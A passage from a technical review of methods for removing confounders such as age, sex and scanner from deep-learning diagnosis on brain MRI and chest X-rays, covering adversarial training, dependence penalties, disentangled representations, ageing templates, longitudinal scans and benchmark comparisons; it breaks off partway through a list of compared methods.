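For images that resembled the training data, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease, a rare dementia, to 0.94 for mild impairment. These figures include the effect of age, which could be very large. The test patients with mild impairment were 72 years old on average, compared with 42 for people without dementia. If ages are roughly normally distributed, age alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.96.

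Leming and Im trained a separate classifier on age, sex, ethnicity and scanner information without the images. The full network's AUROC exceeded this classifier's by 0.28 for Lewy body dementia, 0.22 for Pick's disease and 0.15 for vascular dementia. These differences are evidence that the images helped, though the test set included only nine patients with Pick's disease and 26 with Lewy body dementia. The study used several corrections at once, so we can't tell how much the adversary contributed.

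### Information that a new probe can still find

A confounder head at chance level doesn't prove that the encoder has removed the confounder. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary was trained to predict the writer's race, which had been estimated from location and word choice. After training, the adversary's accuracy was 49%, where chance was 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new probe with the same design as the adversary on the same data. Its accuracy was 56%, and it reached 60% on new tweets.

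Adversarial training had still removed some information, since a probe reached 64.5% accuracy without it. It removed less in other experiments, where the probe's accuracy fell only from 60.1% to 58.5% for gender and from 59.4% to 57.3% for age group.

The likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the adversary trains against it. The encoder can make the current adversary fail by storing the information in a different form, which a new probe can learn once the encoder stops changing. Elazar and Goldberg found that probes could also recover the information from the training examples, which rules out the simpler explanation that the encoder had removed it only from those examples.

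They tried several ways to strengthen the adversary:

- Making it larger helped in some tasks but not others. When race and sentiment were correlated, it made the leak worse, raising the probe's accuracy from 61% to between 64% and 69%.
- Increasing λ also gave mixed results. At λ = 5, one network could no longer learn its main task.
- Using five adversaries at once reduced the probe's accuracy on race from 56.0% to 54.8%. With ten, the main task failed.

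No setting removed all the information, and combining the methods didn't help. Elazar and Goldberg recommend always checking the result with a new probe, preferably on new data.

Other remedies aim to keep the adversary ahead of the encoder. Ganin and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantee holds only if the adversary can learn every rule that the main prediction head can. Otherwise, the disease head could use age information that the adversary can't detect. CF-Net seems to meet this condition, because its two heads have the same number of layers. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) gives the adversary a learning rate five times the encoder's. Dinsdale and colleagues train their adversary before unlearning begins and update it before each change to the encoder.

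Adversarial training still often removes attributes only partially. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), which doesn't use images, applied adversarial training at several strengths and then tested the representations with a linear probe. It reports that the training only partly suppressed attributes such as sex.

More fundamentally, the adversary may rely on the wrong features. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) analyses an ideal case in which one part of the representation describes the confounder perfectly and another part describes only the main task. If the two are correlated, a standard classifier for the confounder can still give some weight to the task features. Removing what the classifier uses then damages the task features and may leave part of the confounder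 behind.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a classifier that predicts profession, with gender as the confounder. The encoder must combine two features, profession and gender, into a single number. Using profession alone leaves the adversary at 50% accuracy and the profession classifier at 100%, but so does one combination of profession and gender. Training produces the combination because it separates the professions by a wider margin. In experiments on text, they found that adversarially trained classifiers often retained about as much of the confounder as ordinary ones.

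The proof assumes a fixed encoder followed by linear layers, so it doesn't show that a deep network for brain MRI must fail in this way. Training the adversary only on people with the same diagnosis should also reduce the problem, because it weakens the correlation the proof depends on. CF-Net's probe result is consistent with this, but it comes from one dataset.

### Unstable training

Ordinary training reduces one error, whereas adversarial training seeks a balance between parts with opposing aims and may never settle. In early tests, Leming and colleagues found that applying CF-Net's method to several confounders often led to mode collapse, in which an adversarial network produces nearly the same output whatever the input. They attribute this to CF-Net's third, separate training step and designed MUCRAN to use only two. But with more complex encoders such as ResNet, MUCRAN either failed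 to converge or performed worse than it did with a simple network of four convolutional layers.

Dinsdale and colleagues report that another remedy, the confusion loss, was much more stable than gradient reversal, and that the results didn't depend much on the weights they chose. The confusion loss still failed when sex and age were correlated and they applied it to everyone, so it still requires a balanced subset.

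Some researchers avoid using an adversary. In *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) replace it with a single information-theoretic objective that training can minimise directly. They report results as good as those of adversarial methods or better. Shah and colleagues, who include all three CF-Net researchers, argue that adversarial methods don't scale well to several confounders and propose their recursive regression layer instead. In their tests, however, BR-Net removed most of the effect of a single simulated confounder. It scored 0.04 to 0.07 on their main accuracy measure, where lower is better, compared with 0.18 to 0.28 for an ordinary network and 0.02 to 0.03 for the recursive layer.

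### Losing signs of disease

Adversarial training can remove information useful for diagnosis even when the adversary is stable and powerful. The confounder head can predict age from hippocampal volume even if it trains only on controls, so training can push the encoder to discard one of the best signs of Alzheimer's disease.

An adversarially trained encoder can remove age without losing information about the disease if another region reveals age but not the disease. Suppose ageing shrinks two regions by the same amount, and the disease shrinks only the first. Each volume alone reveals age, but the difference between them depends only on the disease. An encoder that represents the difference keeps the diagnosis and removes age. Residualisation does something similar using the patient's recorded age, which an adversarially trained encoder usually doesn't receive. The encoder has only the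 scan, and if the scan contains no good reference for age, removing age also removes some information about the disease.

Hwang and colleagues separated ageing from Alzheimer's disease, which suggests that such references exist, at least among regional volumes. It is less clear whether an encoder finds them in practice. CF-Net's results come from HIV, where the overlap with ageing may differ, and MUCRAN brought no gain in Alzheimer's disease across all scans.

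Leming and Im think their adversary removed useful information in one case. Their network performed much worse on CT and PET than on MRI. In their data, having a PET scan was a sign of probable illness, so removing information about the scan type may also have removed signs of disease that the network couldn't separate from it. The network may also have performed worse because its training data included few CT and PET images.

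Lowering λ limits the damage but leaves more of the confounder in the representation. The experiments on puberty and on correlated age and sex showed that training the adversary on controls or on a balanced subset is more selective. Both remedies need patients and controls whose ages overlap. Zhao and colleagues write that if everyone in one group is older than everyone in the other, no method that relies on the data alone can guarantee to remove the bias.

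## Splitting the representation into disease and metadata parts

Researchers can let the encoder keep information about age in a separate part of the representation that the disease head never receives, whereas adversarial training tries to remove that information. They divide the encoder's output into two lists of numbers, z₁ and z₂. One head predicts the diagnosis from z₁, another predicts age or sex from z₂, and a penalty discourages dependence between the two lists.

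Müller and Berens write the training objective in a general form:

½ (disease error + confounder error) + λ × D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the disease and metadata parts depend on each other, and λ sets the weight given to this dependence. The encoder produces only four numbers per image, two for each part, and each head is a linear classifier.

The split alone doesn't prevent a shortcut. If λ is zero and age predicts the diagnosis, the encoder can lower the disease error by putting age into z₁ as well as z₂. The penalty raises the loss when age is in both parts. But D doesn't refer to age, so it keeps age out of z₁ only if z₂ contains it. The second head is therefore needed to make the encoder put age into z₂. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce that head's error, whereas gradient reversal adjusts it to increase the error.

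### Three penalties

The first common choice for D is distance correlation. For a batch of N scans, we calculate the distance between every pair of scans in z₁, which gives an N × N table, and do the same for z₂. From each entry we subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add the average of the whole table. If A and B are the resulting tables:

dCov(z₁, z₂) = √( (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ )

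dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √( dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂) )

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a true value of 0 means independence. This penalty needs no extra network, but it is calculated on one batch at a time during training, and small samples bias it upward. Müller and Berens trained on batches of 50 chest X-rays.

The second choice is mutual information, which measures how far the real combinations of z₁ and z₂ are from those we would get if the parts were independent. It is also zero only under independence, but we can't calculate it directly because we don't know the distributions. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains another network, T, to give each combination a score. Real pairs take z₁ and z₂ from the same scan, and shuffled pairs take them from different scans:

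I(z₁; z₂) ≥ average of T over real pairs − log( average of eᵀ over shuffled pairs )

Training adjusts T to maximize the right-hand side and the encoder to minimize it. The right-hand side equals the true mutual information only if T is the best possible network. For example, if T scores every pair zero, the right-hand side is zero however dependent the parts are.

The encoder therefore minimises a lower bound, and the quantity it bounds may still be high when the bound is low. The bound may be low because the parts are independent, or because T is too weak or out of date to detect their dependence. The same ambiguity arises when an adversary fails to predict age. The usual remedy is to update T several times for each encoder update, and a similar remedy is used for adversaries.

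The third choice, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a kernel k, a measure of similarity that is high for two nearby points and close to zero for distant ones:

MMD = average k within z₁ + average k within z₂ − 2 × average k between z₁ and z₂

With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, this penalty is zero only if z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, which is different from being independent. If z₂ is an exact copy of z₁, the penalty is zero even though each part completely determines the other. The penalty is large if the parts are independent but the values of z₁ lie around 0 and those of z₂ around 10.

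Used in this way, maximum mean discrepancy can score a bad split better than a good one. In Müller and Berens' benchmark, a probe could still recover the confounder from the disease part after training with this penalty alone. The measure does work for other comparisons. We can compare real pairs with shuffled pairs to test whether the parts are independent, or compare z₁ between men and women to test whether it contains information about sex.

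### When the labels are correlated

Even a perfect measure of independence conflicts with the two prediction tasks if age and diagnosis are correlated. If z₁ determines the diagnosis and z₂ determines the age group, the two parts must be at least as dependent as the labels:

I(z₁; z₂) ≥ I(diagnosis; age group)

The conflict can be severe. If z₂ identifies the age group without error, a disease part that is independent of z₂ must also be independent of age. That is marginal independence, so the bound by Zhao and Gordon applies. For equal numbers of patients and controls, and of old and young people, the limits are:

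| Patients who are old, and controls who are young | Mutual information of the labels | Distance correlation of the labels | Highest possible accuracy with independent parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.8 | 60% |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.9 | 55% |

The second row is the earlier worked example. The last row has the same correlation strength as the training sets that Müller and Berens built.

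An encoder can reduce the penalty by doing either task worse. It can drop signs of disease from z₁, which makes the diagnosis worse. It can also drop age from z₂, which lets the disease classifier use age in z₁ as a shortcut without any penalty. The second outcome is harder to notice because accuracy on the original cohort stays high.

Researchers can remove the conflict by rebalancing the training cases or by calculating the penalty separately within each diagnosis, which makes the goal independence conditional on diagnosis. CF-Net and unlearning needed a similar restriction on whose scans the adversary received.

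### MIMM on brain scans from two national studies

In *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing*, Fay, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested the mutual-information penalty on brain MRI. Their network, MIMM, uses two-dimensional images and splits the representation in half. They updated the MINE network twice after each encoder update.

The data were 8,326 scans from UK Biobank and the German National Cohort (NAKO), a similar health study. Both studies used the same model of 3-tesla scanner. Fay and colleagues created two confounded tasks:

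- Predicting sex, with the study as the confounder. UK Biobank supplied 90% of the women but only 10% of the men.
- Predicting whether someone was 51 or younger or over 57, with sex as the confounder. Women made up 90% of the younger group and 10% of the older one.

For the first task, they compared accuracy on new scans with the same imbalance and on a test set with the imbalance inverted. On the inverted set, accuracy fell by 15% for a network with the same split but no penalty, and by less than 0.1% for MIMM. They also tried to predict each label from the half of the representation meant for the other label. Accuracy was about 63% without the penalty and 54% with it, compared with 50% by chance. They report the same trend for the second task.

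This is direct evidence from brain MRI that the penalty can prevent a shortcut that the split alone allows. But the labels were sex and age group, which are easier to recognise than early Alzheimer's disease, and the inverted test set came from the same two studies as the training data.

### Several confounders at once

The extended version, MIMM-X (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025), handles several confounders. The encoder produces one part for the main task and one for each confounder, and a single MINE network estimates the mutual information between the main part and all the confounder parts together.

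In the brain experiment, the network predicted age group from one slice through the middle of the brain. The two confounders, sex and study, each matched the age group in 90% of the 2,896 training images. The accuracies below are percentages. The last two columns show how well sex and study could be predicted from the age part on the balanced test set, where 50% is ideal.

| | Age group, same imbalance | Age group, balanced | Age group, inverted | Sex from age part | Study from age part |
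|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split without a penalty | 96.3 | 70.2 | 27.2 | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Distance correlation | 96.2 | 73.4 | 41.7 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| MIMM, one confounder at a time | 74.4 | 58.9 | 45.7 | 40.4 | 41.4 |
| Rebalancing | 91.8 | 87.3 | 81.9 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| MIMM-X | 84.2 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 51.8 | 50.0 |

MIMM-X had almost the same accuracy on all three test sets. The original MIMM did badly, probably because removing one shortcut, sex or study, still leaves the other. Swapping its answers would turn its figures of about 40% into about 60%, so those figures aren't a sign of success either.

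Simple rebalancing did about as well as MIMM-X. It scored 4.7 percentage points higher on the balanced test set and 0.9 points lower on the inverted one. With 538 images, the 0.9-point difference could easily be due to chance. Fay and colleagues argue that MIMM-X needs less computation, because repeating the rare cases more than tripled the size of the training set. Reweighting the cases or sampling them differently might avoid some of the extra computation.

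The comparison with distance correlation is unfair. MIMM-X includes two additions that the distance-correlation network lacked. One raises the weight of any task whose error is above average, so that the easy confounders don't dominate training. The other learns how much attention to give each confounder. When Fay and colleagues removed these additions, MIMM-X failed too:

| Version of MIMM-X | Age group, same imbalance | Age group, inverted | Study from confounder parts, same imbalance |
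|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 46.3% | 54.0% | 99.2% |
| Attention only | 94.2% | 33.2% | 54.6% |
| Error weighting only | 85.6% | 74.2% | 98.2% |
| Both | 84.2% | 82.8% | 100% |

The first two rows appear to show the two ways of avoiding the penalty described above. With neither addition, the age part learned almost nothing about age. With attention only, the confounder parts lost most of their information about the study, and the age part used the shortcut. Checking the confounder head is therefore as important as checking the main one, because a low penalty means very little if the confounder head can't predict the confounder.

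The successful version didn't achieve full independence either. On the test set with the same imbalance as the training data, the confounder parts identified the study perfectly. If the two age groups were about equally large, an age part independent of the study could have predicted age correctly at most 60% of the time, but its accuracy was 84.2%. The age part must therefore still have been correlated with the study on this test set, as age itself was. The near-chance results on balanced data suggest something closer to conditional independence.

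Fay and colleagues repeated the comparison on CheXpert, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis. When they linked both sex and age to this diagnosis, MIMM-X reached 70.4% accuracy on the inverted test set and rebalancing 70.3%, compared with 42.6% for the split without a penalty. In a third experiment, they linked only sex to the diagnosis and left age and other lung diseases as they occurred in the data. MIMM-X reached 70.2% on the inverted set and rebalancing 69.4%.

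These experiments had at most three confounders, all of which the researchers specified in advance. A scanner difference that nobody recorded would have no part of the representation assigned to it, and the penalty wouldn't keep it out of the disease part.

### MedIDL: three parts without a dependence penalty

*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedIDL, a framework that divides the representation into three parts. An encoder reduces each scan to 64 numbers, which go to three heads. The disease head learns from the diagnosis, and the metadata head learns from age, sex and, where available, the site. The third head is meant to capture differences between people with the same diagnosis and metadata. MedIDL rescales this head's output to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across each batch.

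The metadata head doesn't predict age directly. It learns to make people of similar ages have similar features. For every pair of people i and j in a batch, the target similarities are:

age: 1 − |aᵢ − aⱼ|, with ages rescaled to run from 0 to 1

sex or site: 1 if they are the same, 0 if they differ

If the ages in a dataset run from 55 to 95, a 65-year-old and a 75-year-old have a target similarity of 0.75. Their measured similarity is the cosine of the angle between their feature vectors. The similarity loss is the average squared difference between the target and measured similarities across pairs. This lets the features follow a curve as age increases, whereas ordinary regression assumes a straight line.

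Finally, a decoder tries to reconstruct the original input from all three parts together, so that the split doesn't lose information. The full objective is:

disease error + 1.0 × similarity loss + 0.6 × reconstruction loss

Nothing in this objective requires the three parts to be orthogonal, although Zhang and colleagues describe them that way. The disease head receives all 64 numbers from the encoder, and the objective does not penalize it for using age. The similarity loss may even strengthen the encoder's representation of age, since Brown and colleagues deliberately produced that effect by training an extra head to predict age.

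Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the parts are separate. They checked whether people who were similar in one part of the representation were also similar in age, sex or site, and report that each of these was strongly related only to its own features. However, a comparison of overall similarity can miss information stored in a few of the 64 numbers. A stricter test would train a probe to predict age, sex or site from the disease part, using only people with the same diagnosis.

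The evaluation of MedIDL used seven datasets, two of which contain different scans of the same people. The last column shows the accuracy of always predicting the largest group.

| Dataset and scan type | Groups | MedIDL accuracy | Largest-group rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD-200, functional MRI | 275 with ADHD, 205 healthy | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| Schizophrenia, functional MRI | 137 patients, 190 healthy | 70.0% | 58.1% |
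| Schizophrenia, diffusion MRI | the same people | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| Age-related hearing loss, functional MRI | 130 patients, 154 with normal hearing-test results, 112 healthy | 86.2% | 38.9% |
| PPMI, diffusion MRI | 152 with Parkinson's disease, 41 healthy | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| ADNI, T1-weighted MRI | 201 with mild impairment, 238 healthy | 85.7% | 54.2% |
| Tuberculosis, chest X-ray | 204 patients, 300 healthy | 87.6% | 59.5% |

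Zhang and colleagues report that MedIDL was more accurate than every rival method on all seven datasets. On ADNI, it beat the best rival, which reached 84.5%, by 1.25 percentage points. That difference corresponds to five or six of the 439 people, and MedIDL's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the five test folds. The group's earlier version for functional MRI had average gains of 0.5%, 1.7% and 2.1% on three datasets.

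Higher accuracy on these datasets doesn't show that MedIDL avoids shortcuts. In ADHD-200, 71% of the children with ADHD were boys, compared with 49% of the healthy children. Classifying every boy as having ADHD and every girl as healthy would give an accuracy of 62.7%, only 2.5 percentage points below MedIDL's. A network that stopped using sex as a cue might well become less accurate on this dataset.

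The appendix describes fivefold cross-validation within each dataset, with 60% of the data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. No test used an unseen cohort or changed the link between metadata and diagnosis, and the appendix doesn't mention keeping any site out of training or matching the test groups by age or sex.

Two other comparisons have the same problem. Accuracy fell when Zhang and colleagues removed the metadata head, which they take as evidence that age, sex and site are the main confounders. But learning to recognise age could also have raised accuracy by helping the encoder learn useful anatomy, or by making a shortcut easier to use. They also found that regressing out the metadata left accuracy almost unchanged, and concluded that regression doesn't correct the bias well enough. Accuracy within the same cohort can't show how well regression corrects the bias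 either.

### Templates of normal ageing

None of these designs defines which anatomical changes belong in the disease part. The hippocampus shrinks with both age and Alzheimer's disease, so its volume cannot be cleanly assigned to either part. Other methods first model how normal ageing changes the brain, then treat the remaining change as disease.

In *A Deformation-Based Morphometry Framework for Disentangling Alzheimer's Disease from Normal Aging*, Fu, Smedby and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 1,352 scans of cognitively normal people from OASIS-3. For any age, the network generates a template, a sharp image of a typical healthy brain. They calculated how each point must move to turn the template for age 60 into the one for age 90, then divided this movement by 30 to get v₀, the pattern of one year of normal ageing.

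To assess a new scan, they calculate the movements v that turn the 60-year-old template into that person's brain. At each point, they split v into two scores:

ageing score = (v · v₀) / ‖v₀‖²

disease score = ‖ v − ageing score × v₀ ‖

Suppose one year of ageing moves a point 0.1 mm to the right, and in a patient's scan the point lies 2 mm to the right and 0.5 mm up. The ageing score is 20, so this point looks like that of a typical 80-year-old. The disease score is 0.5, which is the upward movement that normal ageing doesn't explain.

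Fu and colleagues applied the scores to 326 other scans of normal people and 688 scans of people who had Alzheimer's dementia or later developed it. They adjusted the scores for age. The table gives the difference between group averages in standard deviations, with positive numbers where the more impaired group scored higher:

| Region and comparison | Ageing score | Disease score |
|---|---|---|
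| Ventricles, normal versus mild dementia | 0.90 | −0.16 |
| Hippocampus and amygdala, normal versus very mild impairment | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Hippocampus and amygdala, normal versus mild dementia | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Hippocampus and amygdala, very mild impairment versus mild dementia | 0.06 | 0.37 |

In the ventricles, the disease looked almost entirely like faster ageing. In the hippocampus and amygdala, it looked partly like ageing at first, but the later stages differed mainly in the disease score. Removing everything that resembles ageing would therefore discard real signs of disease, especially early ones. Even people who had no measurable impairment when scanned but later developed dementia had whole-brain ageing scores 0.40 standard deviations higher than the normal group.

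A more basic problem, which Fu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the disease score includes every difference from the template that doesn't look like ageing, so a healthy person with an unusually shaped hippocampus gets a high score. They trained and tested the method only on OASIS-3, partly to avoid differences between datasets, so we don't know how well the templates would work at another hospital.

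### What repeated scans add

A second scan of the same person helps separate disease from individual anatomy. Suppose a patient's naturally large hippocampus measures 7,800 mm³ and a healthy person's naturally small one measures 6,500 mm³. On a single scan, the healthy person looks more ill. Two years later, the volumes are 7,400 and 6,400 mm³, so the patient has lost 200 mm³ a year and the healthy person 50. Comparing each person's two scans removes differences that don't change over time, including most of the effects of sex and head size.

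*Longitudinal Self-Supervised Learning* (2020), an earlier method, used repeated scans to find a single direction of brain ageing in the representation. In ADNI, people with Alzheimer's disease moved along this direction faster than healthy people, and those with mild impairment were in between. The difference was larger at younger ages. With only one direction, the method can't separate disease from unusually fast ageing.

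Ouyang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Normal Aging From Severity of Disease via Weak Supervision*, added a second direction for disease. The method needs repeated scans and a label of normal or diseased for each person, but no measure of severity. Zhang and Shi (2025), in *Surface-based Multi-Axis Longitudinal Disentanglement Using Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease*, set out the steps in their own adaptation of it:

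1. The encoder turns an earlier and a later scan of one person into representations. The difference between them is Δz.
2. For healthy people, training makes Δz point along the ageing direction a, by minimising 1 − cos(Δz, a).
3. For people with impairment or dementia, the method subtracts the ageing part, leaving Δz − (Δz · a)a. Training makes this remainder point along the disease direction d, which is at right angles to a.
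4. A decoder reconstructs the scans, so that the representation keeps the anatomy.

The ageing speed and the disease speed are the movement along each direction divided by the time between scans. Two further penalties keep the disease movement of healthy people small and make the ageing speeds of the two groups similar.

That last penalty assigns any extra speed in patients to the disease direction, which is an assumption about the disease. Fu and colleagues' templates instead count movement that looks like ageing as ageing. The methods therefore can't show whether Alzheimer's disease is partly accelerated ageing. The right angle between a and d also doesn't make the two scores independent, since people further along one direction may also tend to be further along the other.

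Ouyang and colleagues report that, in data from 632 people in ADNI, the two directions separated normal ageing from the severity of impairment. Their pre-training method also gave higher balanced accuracy on two classification tasks than other pre-training methods.

Alzheimer's disease doesn't progress the same way in everyone, so Zhang and Shi tested a version with several disease directions on cortical thickness maps from 1,321 people in ADNI. Two directions worked best. With two, the disease speeds of healthy people and patients with Alzheimer's disease differed by 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.54 for a single direction. If the speeds are roughly normally distributed, a difference of 0.63 corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.67.

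They also used the representations to predict which people with mild impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease. Balanced accuracy was 52.5% with an ordinary autoencoder, 56.9% with one disease direction and 59.5% with two. The best result for amyloid status was 53.7%. These are small improvements on near-chance performance. The directions may be more useful for describing how a disease progresses than for diagnosing it.

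Researchers can also give the network the time between scans. *Learning-based inference of longitudinal image changes* trained a network to compare two scans of one person and predict the change in a clinical dementia score, using 3,616 scans of 749 people with mild impairment from ADNI. The network also received the time interval, and the interval multiplied by sex, so it didn't need to estimate ordinary ageing from the images. This accounts for average ageing in men and women, but it doesn't separate disease from ageing in a healthy person whose brain ages faster than average.

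Repeated scans have practical drawbacks too. Many patients have only one scan when they need a diagnosis. The changes between scans are also small. The healthy person in the example above lost only 1.5% of the hippocampus in two years, so a modest measurement error could hide or double the loss. And if a hospital replaces its scanner between visits, the images will change for reasons unrelated to ageing or disease.

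## Direct comparisons of the methods

Researchers who propose a correction usually choose the dataset, the confounder and the methods to compare it with, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. A few studies have trained models with several corrections on the same images. The most thorough use chest X-rays and eye scans rather than brain MRI.

### Ten ways of training on the same images

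Müller and Berens compared ordinary training, rebalancing, adversarial training and the three dependence penalties. They also combined rebalancing with adversarial training and with each penalty, which makes ten versions in all. They used three datasets:

- Morpho-MNIST contains handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the confounder was whether the strokes were thin or thick.
- CheXpert supplied the chest X-rays, with fluid around the lungs as the diagnosis and sex as the confounder.
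- The eye scans were optical coherence tomography images, which show the retina in cross-section. The diagnosis was drusen, small deposits under the retina. The confounder was an artificial filter that removed a narrow band of detail, to imitate noise from a scanner.

From each dataset they picked training images so that each label was about evenly split, but the two labels matched in 95% of cases. For the X-rays, 95% of the images came from one pairing of sex and diagnosis, such as ill men and healthy women, and 5% came from the opposite pairing. They then tested every network on the original test set, on a balanced one with no link between the labels, and on an inverted one where 95% of the images came from the combinations that were rare in training.

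The ordinary network in this benchmark also had a split representation and a head for the confounder, but no penalty to keep the parts independent. The AUROCs below are percentages, averaged over five training folds. On the X-rays, every method had the same AUROC on the original and balanced test sets, probably because sex and fluid are only weakly linked in the original set.

| Method | X-rays, original or balanced | X-rays, inverted | Sex read from the disease part | Eye scans, inverted | Training time on X-rays |
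|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79 | 46 | 85% | 74 | 6 min |
| Rebalancing | 88 | 84 | 67% | 90 | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 83 | 64 | 69% | 93 | 19 min |
| Adversarial + rebalancing | 85 | 72 | 61% | 92 | 8 min |
| Distance correlation | 79 | 49 | 76% | 88 | 14 min |
| Distance correlation + rebalancing | 88 | 85 | 54% | 98 | 3 min |
| Mutual information (MINE) | 88 | 85 | 52% | 97 | 52 min |
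| Mutual information + rebalancing | 86 | 84 | 50% | 97 | 23 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 74 | 49 | 82% | 82 | 5 min |
| Maximum mean discrepancy + rebalancing | 82 | 77 | 60% | 93 | 1 min |

The ordinary network had an AUROC of 46% on the inverted X-rays, which is no better than guessing. A rule based on sex alone would have scored 5%, so the network was still detecting some signs of fluid. Even on the original test set, it scored nine points below the network trained on rebalanced data.

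Distance correlation barely helped on the X-rays by itself, but with rebalancing it was among the best methods. When the labels are this strongly linked, the two parts of the representation can't both predict well and be independent of each other, and rebalancing removes that conflict. The same conflict applies to mutual information, so it is less clear why that method worked without rebalancing. One possible reason is that it trained for much longer, with 132 passes through the X-rays compared with 19 for distance correlation.

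The adversarial result comes from the basic design, which applies gradient reversal to all subjects. CF-Net and unlearning did better when their confounder heads were trained only on controls or a balanced subset. Rebalancing the whole training set has a similar purpose, but it raised the adversarial score on the inverted X-rays only from 64 to 72, and the result varied a lot between folds (standard deviation 9).

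### Rebalancing scores well but leaves sex readable

Müller and Berens checked what the disease part contained by guessing each patient's sex from the 30 people whose values for that part were most similar. They used the balanced test set, where the guesses would be right 50% of the time if the disease part contained only the diagnosis.

After rebalancing, sex could be guessed correctly from the encoder's features 67% of the time, yet the AUROC on the inverted X-rays was 84, with a standard deviation of 5. That is indistinguishable from the 85 of the two best methods, which had lowered the accuracy of the guess to 52% and 54%. Rebalancing makes sex useless for predicting the diagnosis in training, so relying on it does not improve the disease head's predictions there, but the encoder is not forced to remove it.

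The adversarial network is an especially clear example of the difference between encoding sex and using it to make predictions. Sex could be predicted about equally well from the adversarial and rebalanced networks (69% and 67%), but the adversarial network's AUROC on the inverted X-rays was 20 points lower.

These X-ray results suggest that rebalancing is enough for a hospital that wants one fixed classifier for one diagnosis. Removing sex from the disease part matters more if someone later reuses the encoder and trains a new head on other data. If sex and diagnosis are linked in those data, the new head could learn the shortcut.

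The case for splitting the representation is stronger on the eye scans. Rebalancing alone reached an AUROC of 90 on the inverted set, with a standard deviation of 9, and the filter could still be read from the disease part of the representation 80% of the time. Adding distance correlation raised the AUROC to 98 and lowered the 80% to 55%. Müller and Berens conclude that the combination is better than rebalancing alone, but this rests mainly on the eye scans, because the difference was only one point on both the digits and the X-rays. The eye-scan confounder was also artificial, and the whole test set had only 500 images from 225 patients.

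Rebalancing doesn't always leave the confounder readable, as the MIMM-X experiment on brain slices showed.

### The strength of the link

Müller and Berens varied the strength of the link between confounder and diagnosis in the training data and always tested on the same inverted distribution. On the X-rays, several corrections already helped when 70% to 85% of the people of one sex were ill. The worked example, where 80% of the old people are ill, falls in this range.

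On the other two datasets, the methods helped only when the link was stronger. On the digits, no method helped much until the share exceeded 85%. At 95%, most gained 5 to 10 points over ordinary training, and at 98% the best gained 25 to 30. On the eye scans, gains appeared at around 90% and reached 40 to 50 points at 98%. The adversarial method did well on the eye scans at 95% but not at 98%. On the X-rays, it did worse above 90% unless the data were rebalanced.

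In ordinary ADNI data, the link between sex and diagnosis is far weaker than any of these, so correcting for sex there may help little. Links of 95% are more likely when researchers pool datasets, as in the earlier example of adding HCP to a Parkinson's dataset. Müller and Berens describe a widely used COVID-19 chest X-ray collection in which almost all the positive images came from a single source.

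On the digits, training took 501 minutes for mutual information and three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing. The two performed about equally well, so Müller and Berens consider distance correlation with rebalancing the more practical choice.

The benchmark has several limits for brain MRI research. It includes no brain scans, and each experiment has one known confounder with two values, so age would have to be split into groups. All the corrections require a recorded value of the confounder for every training image, which researchers may not have for every difference between scanners. Müller and Berens also warn that a network may switch to another shortcut once a correction removes the first.

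Another limit is that the representation has only four numbers. In some networks the disease part even collapsed onto a single line. Encoders for brain MRI often produce hundreds of numbers, which leaves many more ways for a penalty to miss information about a confounder. Finally, the test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the benchmark tests a change in the link but not a change of hospital.

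### When the patients' ages change

Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, treated age as a continuous variable and varied patients' ages between training and testing. Their tasks were detecting an enlarged heart in MIMIC-CXR and fluid around the lungs in CheXpert.

They first let a network train on all the X-rays once, then measured how difficult each image was for it:

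difficulty = | predicted probability of disease − true label |

The average difficulty of classifying people changed almost linearly with age, with an absolute correlation above 0.9. Older people were easier to classify if they were ill and harder if they weren't. A network that uses old age as evidence of disease would produce this pattern, but so would a disease that looks like ageing. Dukart and colleagues found the same kind of errors when classifying Alzheimer's disease in age-matched groups.

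The correction of Kurian and colleagues flattens this line without removing age from the representation. In every training batch, it fits a line separately for ill and healthy people:

difficulty ≈ α + β × age

It then adds the squared slopes to the training error:

disease error + λ × (C₁β₁² + C₀β₀²)

Ages run from 0 for the youngest to 1 for the oldest. If the average difficulty of ill people falls from 0.6 at the youngest age to 0.3 at the oldest, the slope is −0.3, which adds 0.09 to the bracket before the weight C. C is the variance of the ages in the batch divided by 0.25, the largest possible variance, so a batch of people of similar ages has little influence.

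The method also gives less weight to people who lie far from the line, because their images may be difficult for other reasons, such as a wrong label. Removing this step made little difference on MIMIC-CXR, where the average result on the unfairness measure below (lower is better) rose from 20.8% to 21.3%. Leaving out the weight C raised it to 22.8%.

To test the methods under shift, Kurian and colleagues sampled the training and test patients with increasingly different ages. They describe the training patients as getting younger and the test patients older, although the sampling formula they print would do the reverse. They compared their method with five others:

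- ordinary training
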